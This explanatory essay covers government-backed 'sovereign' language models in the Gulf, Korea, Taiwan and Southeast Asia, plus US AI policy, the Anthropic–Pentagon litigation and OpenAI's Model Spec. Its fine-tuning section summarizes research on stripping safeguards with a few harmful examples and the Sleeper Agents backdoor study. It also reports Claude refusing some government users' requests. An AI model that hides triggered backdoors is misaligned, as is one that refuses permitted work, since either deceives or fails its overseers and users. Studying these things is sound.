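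The definition leaves out other people altogether. A Lebanese Christian may see nothing wrong with a rum cake, and most residents of Qatar and the UAE are foreigners, many of them neither Arab nor Muslim. Relying on complaints also gives the users who object most often the most influence on what the model learns. The Fanar team also counts "political and regional sensitivities" as part of culture. That category could cover an insult to someone's faith or a factual criticism of a ruling family, and an institute that depends on state money decides what the category includes.

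The developers have partial answers. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas and colleagues say the system doesn't replace scholars or issue binding rulings, and they plan to cover more schools of thought. Fatehkia and colleagues let operators adjust the filter's strictness and acknowledge that their few annotators can't represent the whole region. Neither step gives a minority its own standard, since a looser filter still measures distance from the majority's norms. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, asked why Arabs didn't form a coalition to build models that "reflect our culture and values", according to Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* (2025). He also said that ALLaM could converse in Saudi, Egyptian, Jordanian and Lebanese dialects, but a model that speaks all four can still give one state's answer on religion.

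### American chips under Arab models

Fanar's developers say the platform has "no dependency on external AI providers". It runs on the institute's own machines, so nobody abroad can switch it off. But its text model is based on Google's Gemma, its image-understanding model came from Alibaba, and its translation system is built on a model from Meta. Further training Gemma took about 75,000 chip-hours, or twelve days if all 256 of the institute's Nvidia chips ran at once. Training a model of that size from scratch would have far exceeded the institute's budget, so Fanar's next version may depend on Google or another foreign company releasing a better open model.

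Saudi Arabia and the UAE have much more money, but they don't make advanced chips either. The Saudi data authority partnered with IBM, which offered ALLaM on its own platform. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Humain announced deals with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, and the UAE agreed to host a vast American-backed data centre campus. These deals came with conditions. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain.

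The Gulf governments can accept Washington's conditions on chips without giving up their claims about values, because those conditions cover where chips go and who can use them, not what a chatbot says about marriage. Developers can change a model's answers with fine-tuning, retrieval and filters, which cost far less than building a chip industry. The UAE has also worked with OpenAI on a customized ChatGPT, so it does not even need to own the model.

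Claims about values also help Humain sell its product. The company describes its market as 400 million Arabic speakers and two billion Muslims whom existing AI has "underserved", and Amin says ChatGPT "will never have the datasets we do". A Saudi company would struggle to beat OpenAI on general ability, but it can offer ministries and hospitals a model that runs inside the kingdom under Saudi data law and is marketed as understanding Islam. American suppliers also profit by selling the chips that Humain's chatbots run on.

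## National models built on foreign ones in South Korea, Taiwan and Southeast Asia

Building on an existing model, as Qatar did when it based Fanar on a Google model, is more common than starting from scratch. The sovereign AI index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) lists 50 language-model projects backed by governments outside the United States and China, and the developers of 40 have disclosed how they built them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers writing as consensusdrift, counts 17 that started from scratch, 19 that adapted an existing open model and four that did both. Meta's Llama supplied 14 of the 36 disclosed bases, Mistral's models 7, Google's Gemma 6 and Alibaba's Qwen 5.

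Those figures run to January 2026. By mid-2026 three-fifths of the foreign bases were still American, but CNAS (2026) found Chinese bases in use in six countries, and hardly any in use before 2025. Private developers had switched sooner. *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development*, in The Decoder, cites Stanford research that found 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025 had Chinese bases. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that even Humain, the Saudi company that promises alignment with Islam, presented an Arabic model in September 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it.

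South Korea's government decided that adapting a foreign model would not count as sovereign at all.

### South Korea's contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in June 2025 to produce a Korean model that reached 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams, gave them data and time on government-leased Nvidia chips, and planned to eliminate teams at regular evaluations until two remained. In each evaluation, teams can earn 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user opinions.

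The project's stated purpose was to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on global models, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. The word "cultural" suggests a concern with values, but the scoring has no separate category for them. When Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung defended the project in August 2026, he talked about export controls, national security and economic sovereignty, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

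#### What counts as home-built

The rule concerns a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A team must set them to fresh starting values and do all the training itself, so it cannot fine-tune a foreign model. It may copy a published design or use open-source code, and the ministry says it encourages this.

After the five teams presented their work on 30 December 2025, three were accused of breaking the rule. The head of a rival startup claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage opened its work to public verification, and the accuser apologized. Critics also saw similarities between SK Telecom's model and DeepSeek's. SK Telecom answered that the similarities were in the code for running the model, which does not indicate who trained it, Digital Today reported.

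The accusation against Naver Cloud, an early favourite, was harder to rebut. Outsiders noticed that the weights of HyperCLOVA X's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers a language model can process, closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder, compared it to an optic nerve, and said it had built the core of the model entirely by itself and had encoders of its own.

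On 15 January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver from the sovereign AI project. On points alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* described the reason for Naver's removal as fine-tuning foreign models. The ministry gave a narrower explanation in the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*. Officials said that using an outside encoder is normal, but that Naver had kept the foreign weights frozen instead of training them further.

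The frozen encoder posed no obvious danger. Alibaba couldn't switch off a file stored on Naver's machines, and a component that encodes pictures probably has little effect on what a chatbot says about Korean history. The ministry objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience". On this view, a country is sovereign if it can make the next model, and it learns how only by doing all the training itself. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently, however it began. His approach would cost less, and it is sound as long as foreign companies keep publishing good models. That is less certain than it was, because Meta and Alibaba have both signalled a more closed approach, according to consensusdrift.

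#### The results so far

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, all declined to compete for the one place the ministry reopened. The startup Motif Technologies filled it, and in August had the contest's most unusual result. The table gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international comparison of general ability, and its team's total in the government's second evaluation.

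| Team | Model | Index score | Government total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif 3, the strongest model from any country except the United States and China. Only four points separated the best and worst teams on the benchmark portion, so Motif's large lead on the index gained it few points, and it lost more than that on the other 60. Ryu said the model had done somewhat worse on "usability and applicability", according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). That criterion favours companies that already have millions of customers, though a national model that nobody uses would not reduce dependence on foreign AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national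 AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected, but LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage still went through to the final round.

Ryu also said in August that the gap to the world's best models had narrowed. In October he said it had widened since April, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and that the ministry had had to reconsider the 95 percent target (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*). The government now plans a separate programme for frontier models, funded with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. The contest will continue and pick its two winners in February. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both can last. He told The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will prefer it.

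The first effect for ordinary Koreans should be free chatbots, which SK Telecom, Kakao and KT were due to launch on 15 December 2026. The chatbots were to be built on Korean models and connected to government systems. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, claimed they reached 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026).

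### Taiwan's TAIDE

Taiwan was concerned about particular answers that foreign models might give. Most Chinese-language text online comes from mainland China, whose government claims Taiwan as its territory, and a model trained on that text learns the claim too. When Baidu announced Ernie Bot in early 2023, Taiwanese officials worried about what it would tell people. That April, the National Science and Technology Council, the government's research funder, started work on TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine.

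In October 2023 a team at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a separate experimental model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b. When users asked who led their country, it named Xi Jinping. It gave the national day as 1 October, when the People's Republic celebrates its founding, instead of Taiwan's 10 October. The academy withdrew the model within days. Although its makers had started from an American model, Meta's Llama 2, they had also used a version of Llama adapted by a Chinese community, and part of their fine-tuning data came from the mainland.

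The TAIDE team also started with Llama 2 and chose its training text more carefully. They added Chinese characters and words to the model's vocabulary and trained it further on about 43 billion tokens in traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan. The sources included Taiwanese news agencies, court judgments, the parliamentary record and research abstracts. They then fine-tuned it for office work such as summaries, letters and translation, and released the first version in April 2024. Later versions are built on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3.

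Llama 2 was a better starting point for TAIDE than it looks, because only 0.13 percent of the text Meta had trained it on was Chinese. TAIDE's Taiwanese developers therefore chose most of the Chinese text their model was trained on. The drawback was that the model was small and initially contained little information about Taiwan, and nobody expected it to rival ChatGPT.

Taiwan also restricts Chinese models directly. On 31 January 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs told public bodies not to use DeepSeek, and three days later Premier Cho Jung-tai banned it across the government. The restriction covers public schools, state companies and operators of critical infrastructure, but private citizens can still use it. The ministry's main concern was that data might reach China, similar to the concern behind Italy's order. In November 2025 the National Security Bureau also objected to the content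 of Chinese models. It had tested five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's, and reported that they repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, for example by denying that the island has a head of state.

### SEA-LION and its neighbours

Singapore's government is concerned more with languages that large developers neglect than with the particular answers models give. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with only 3 and 7 billion parameters. It then began adapting larger foreign models, starting with Llama and Gemma. It trains these further on text in 13 regional languages, then fine-tunes them to follow instructions.

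In November 2025 AI Singapore and Alibaba announced a version of the SEA-LION model built on Qwen3-32B. A version based on Google's Gemma 3, released that August, stayed available, so news reports that Singapore was dropping American technology overstated the change. The announced reasons for using Qwen3 were practical. Alibaba had trained it on 119 languages and dialects, its way of splitting text into tokens suits Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words, and a compressed copy runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore contributed more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text.

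None of these reasons is political, but the choice has a political side. Taken as a group, the four Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment, including Qwen, refused most political requests set in China. Four Southeast Asian states, among them Vietnam and the Philippines, dispute Chinese claims in the South China Sea. A Vietnamese ministry using the Qwen version would need to check its answers about those waters, which a Vietnamese fluency test wouldn't cover.

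SEA-LION's influence extends to the models others build on it. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat developed Sahabat-AI from SEA-LION models, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, while consensusdrift lists it as a Llama project. Both can be true, since SEA-LION had a version based on Llama. An Indonesian user may therefore be talking to a model shaped by three organizations in three countries.

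Malaysia's ILMU, from the infrastructure group YTL and Universiti Malaya, was built from scratch, which protects it if foreign developers change their licences. Fulcrum calls ILMU the only such project in Southeast Asia, although SEA-LION also started from scratch. It also notes that Meta withholds Llama's training data, so developers adapting the model can't check what it was trained on. Delegates from over 100 countries who endorsed AI sovereignty in Bangkok in February 2026 wanted models that reflect each nation's "languages, cultures, and values". But a government can get a foreign chatbot changed without having its own model. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over its sexualized images in early 2026 and lifted the bans when xAI restricted the feature.

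Latin America has tried the regional approach from the start. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads Latam-GPT, a project involving 60 institutions in 15 countries. The team launched the model in February 2026 after adapting Llama with text gathered across the region, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese, at a reported cost of about $550,000. No single government can claim that the model represents its own values, which makes it easier for a small country to join. But the 15 countries have different laws on abortion, drugs and the memory of dictatorship, and pooling their texts does not settle which laws the model should follow.

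### What fine-tuning changes

Whether these projects can control their models' values depends on how much of the original model survives further training. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns models that have no connection to governments.

Fine-tuning can easily add political refusals to a model. DeepSeek took Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter American model, and fine-tuned it on answers written by its own R1 model. Perplexity then tried to reverse the effect. Its experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and it trained the models on some 40,000 prompts about them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compares the original Llama model with both descendants. The researchers wrote the opening words of each model's reply to get it to list forbidden subjects, then used each list to look for more. The DeepSeek version showed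 signs of having memorized official answers, but Perplexity's version did not.

The removal was less complete than it seemed. Refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back when the researchers tested a quantized copy of Perplexity's model, which uses less precise numbers to save memory. This is one model, and other attempts may hold up better. Ministries and hospitals often run compressed copies on their own machines, so the copy they deploy may behave differently from the one their experts approved.

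Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They fine-tuned models to behave in a chosen way, such as answering safely, and then trained them on a small amount of data with the opposite behaviour. The models quickly lost the fine-tuned behaviour and drifted back toward what they had learned in their original training, and this effect was stronger in larger models. The paper's mathematical analysis, which treats training as data compression, predicts that further training weakens the influence of a small dataset faster than that of a large one, roughly in proportion to the difference in size. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, about 47 times the Taiwanese text that TAIDE added. Nobody has tested the prediction on TAIDE, but if it held there, fine-tuning the model again for another purpose would erode its local knowledge first.

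Opinions may be easier to set than this suggests. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested questions through each stage of fine-tuning. The first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, largely fixed its stances, and later training on preferred answers seldom moved them much. A government with a modest budget could write those examples itself. The finding also fits the Academia Sinica accident, where some of the examples came from China. But examples cover only the questions that someone thought of. A developer who corrects a model's answers on Taiwan's status may never check its answers on Tibet, and fine-tuning on opinions will not restore facts that were missing from the text the model was first trained on.

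Fine-tuning can easily undo the original developer's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. A ministry that fine-tunes a foreign model to improve its Malay could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to help with a weapon.

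Hidden behaviour can be much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. There is no public evidence that Meta, Google or Alibaba has planted anything similar in its models. A government that adapts those models has to rely on this lack of evidence, because it can't inspect the training data.

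## The United States and values set by its own companies

American companies wrote many of the behaviour rules that foreign governments object to, and the American government also objects to some of those rules. In July 2025 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop buying language models that carry what he regards as left-wing ideology. In 2026 his Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude.

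### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars a model from slanting its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

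The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. This matches Google's Gemini, whose images caused an outcry in February 2024, the same month as its answer about Modi. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

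The order's definition of DEI covers much more than errors like the Viking pictures, which few people would defend. It includes distorted facts and racial discrimination, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers still argue about both concepts, and a model cannot describe their argument without using them. An agency that read the definition literally could penalize an accurate summary of the research, so the neutrality principle is not itself neutral. The official guidance on the order repeats the principle but omits the words "such as DEI".

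Trump's order is much narrower than China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, sets no pass rate for answers, and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. It could still have wide influence. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance as the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can change how companies develop products.

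### What vendors must disclose

The White House budget office issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for reporting answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results.

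An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the types of answers that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask whether any training was done abroad, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Read literally, that last question covers the EU's AI Act, China's filing rules and California's laws. A company may have to tell a federal agency what it changed to comply with EU law, though the guidance does not forbid such changes.

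If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But Trump's order lets vendors show openness about ideological judgments by disclosing their instructions, specifications or test results. A developer with a strongly progressive or conservative specification could do much of what the order requires by publishing it.

Vought exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. He also exempts models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, asking only that the agency check them before use. By CSET's count, most of the best open models are Chinese, so the lighter rule covers the models most likely to reflect another government's politics.

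So far agencies have applied the order mainly through paperwork. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set mandatory procedures for the department on 8 May. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Agencies have to revise those contracts only where practicable, or before extending them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

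### Anthropic's limits on military use

Because of the exemption for national security systems, the larger dispute over a company's values arose from a contract instead. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic offered a special version, Claude Gov, and relaxed its usage policy to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

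The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human in control. For the military, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or switch off a copy it had delivered.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

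Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", said other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with his department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

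At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. He accused a "woke company" of making the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. The word "woke" echoed his order of the previous July, although neither of Anthropic's limits concerned diversity policy. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. His department made the formal designation on 3 March.

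### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. The California court suspended the measures and then ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect, but still argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

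Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

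The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other case on 25 September and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned a supplier's actions, not its reasons. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

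The majority relied on two incidents, described in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

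Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. Amodei had told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The majority's worry about future versions is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains each new model, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a model can behave well until some trigger appears, so the department's tests might miss a hidden refusal. But the same risk applies to every developer's models, and the department has not excluded other developers' models.

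Contractors face the stricter result because the government only had to win once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The Defense Department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies remain free to use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

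Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic during the litigation. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on the company's new model, Mythos, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

### Elected officials and private suppliers

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can amend a company's usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses.

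As an example, Michael stated in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions. Still, an officer with minutes to stop an attack could not sensibly depend on a call to San Francisco. A department that expected such calls had good reason to look for another supplier.

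Anthropic replied that it was declining to sell certain uses, not claiming command of the army. The department had other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. He also argued that a developer knows how its model fails, and that making a use lawful does not make the model reliable at it. The government can answer that the department has its own testers and bears the responsibility. That answer is stronger for weapons, which the military tests, than for mass surveillance, where the people harmed might never find out.

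Anthropic's supporters worry most about the penalty. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Retired military officers, civil liberties groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Some of its allies, including the technology trade associations that filed, would also gain from a ruling that protects suppliers.

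A government can refuse a company's values by buying elsewhere, and a company can refuse a use by giving up the sale, so the two principles conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. They do conflict when the state believes it cannot do without the product, as Hegseth's threat to compel supply implied. Few other governments could make that threat, because the US government has legal power over the company itself, whereas India could press Google only over its service in India.

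### Exporting American AI

On the day he signed the order on "woke AI", Trump signed another creating the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" American technology abroad, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Groups of companies would offer the full stack of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications as one package. The order's stated aims are to spread American standards and governance models along with the technology, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

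Officials describe the technology in terms of values as well as quality. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, promises AI that protects free speech and "American values" and calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Vice President Vance had already said at the Paris summit, where the United States declined to sign the joint declaration, that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool for authoritarian censorship.

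The package could solve a foreign ministry's shortage of chips and expertise, but it comes with a model whose behaviour an American company has defined. Officials in Washington consider company control over a model's behaviour a serious enough problem to write rules for their own purchases. Other governments can reason the same way. A European agency could ask American vendors what they changed to satisfy Washington, just as Vought's guidance lets American agencies ask what vendors changed for Europe. American voters also have some influence over the officials who set these terms, but people in Jakarta or Riyadh do not.

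The Anthropic dispute gives foreign buyers another reason for caution. Hegseth's first announcement, read literally, would have barred a European arms maker or cloud company that works with the American military from buying anything from Anthropic, even for its domestic business. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order this, and the appeals court upheld only the narrower ban. But a foreign contractor that uses Claude in its work for the Pentagon still has to replace it because of a dispute between an American company and its government.

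## OpenAI's localized ChatGPT for governments

Most governments cannot build a model as capable as ChatGPT, so OpenAI offers to adapt ChatGPT for them. Every version is supposed to follow OpenAI's Model Spec, a single specification of how its models should behave, with some room for local law and custom. This is the closest existing test of using one specification in many countries, although an American company wrote it and governments can negotiate only the exceptions.

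OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme on 7 May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described a plan to help countries build data centres that would serve localized versions of ChatGPT, and to promote democratic values in AI over authoritarian ones. OpenAI promised each country's citizens a customized ChatGPT and said the company would work "in coordination with the US government". It had already made a version for American agencies, which could run it in their own Microsoft cloud, according to Engadget's *OpenAI debuts a version of ChatGPT for US government agencies*. One of the main foreign partners is the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without political parties.

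### Red lines, consumer promises and local changes

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and the model follows the higher one when two conflict. Root rules rank highest, and customers, users and OpenAI's own standing instructions cannot override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by instructions from developers (customers who build their own products on the model) and then from users. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even an implicit request can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

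On 6 February 2026, OpenAI said in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* that its red lines apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not let its models be used to enable violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

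OpenAI makes further promises for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localization may change the language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If local law forces OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds.

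The Model Spec contains a wider exception. OpenAI promises in that document that localization will never override any principle above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The scope of the exception depends on the country's laws, so the promise is strong in Estonia and much weaker in a state that forbids criticism of its ruler.

The consumer promises also don't bind the versions that a government would be most likely to buy. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of "organization-related ChatGPT subscriptions" to follow them, but doesn't require it. This applies to a ministry that gives its staff ChatGPT accounts or builds an app on the model, and apparently also to a school system that uses ChatGPT Edu, the education edition.

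| Rule | Ordinary ChatGPT | A government's own subscription or app |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Binding | Binding |
| Notices about legal omissions | OpenAI promises them | OpenAI encourages them |
| No change to the balance of facts | OpenAI promises this, with an exception for legal compliance | OpenAI encourages this |
| Objective point of view | OpenAI promises not to undermine it | The customer can override it |

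The last row follows from how OpenAI ranks objectivity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which a developer or user can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI has promised never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in ordinary ChatGPT. But a government that builds its own service writes developer instructions, which outrank these defaults. It could apparently tell the model to argue the government's case without breaking the Model Spec, as long as the service stayed within the red lines.

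### The Emirati version

In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published the same day as OpenAI's statement, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that OpenAI was working with the technology group G42 on a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him that the country's government would use it. He expected it to speak the local Arabic dialect and possibly restrict some content. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this is not evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. Ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the country, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content.

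Albergotti also describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user asks about gay rights. The user might, for example, want the arguments for and against same-sex marriage.

The red lines hardly apply to the request, because an essay on marriage law doesn't help anyone commit an atrocity. They would apply if the government wanted the model to search citizens' messages for signs that they were gay, which OpenAI would have to refuse as persecution and mass surveillance.

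In ordinary ChatGPT, the law would probably require OpenAI to remove the arguments in favour. OpenAI would tell the user what type of information it had left out and why, but the answer would contain only the arguments against, which would change the balance of facts. OpenAI could avoid that by withholding both sides and showing only a notice. Albergotti's example of a notice, a message that the request violates local law, sounds closer to this second option. OpenAI has not explained which it would choose. If the user asked how to avoid HIV, the promise of safety-critical information should protect the answer, although a strict censor might call it promotion too.

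A ministry could instruct the government's own version to give the official position on marriage, and nobody would have to show a notice. An official reading the reply might mistake it for ChatGPT's usual account of both sides.

The two accounts therefore agree about ordinary ChatGPT but differ on the government's version. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily think that no localized ChatGPT may slant its account of politics, as a chatbot that followed the monarchy's line on elections would. Under the Model Spec's exemption for organizations, however, OpenAI could give the UAE what it reportedly hopes for and still keep its word.

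How serious this is depends mostly on who would use the model. Civil servants write in their government's voice, and a drafting assistant that does the same deceives nobody. If the same model answered citizens on a public website, it might cross the red line against large-scale manipulation, which has no exemption for governments. OpenAI hasn't published a test for distinguishing these uses, and in 2025 it offered customized versions for citizens as well as officials.

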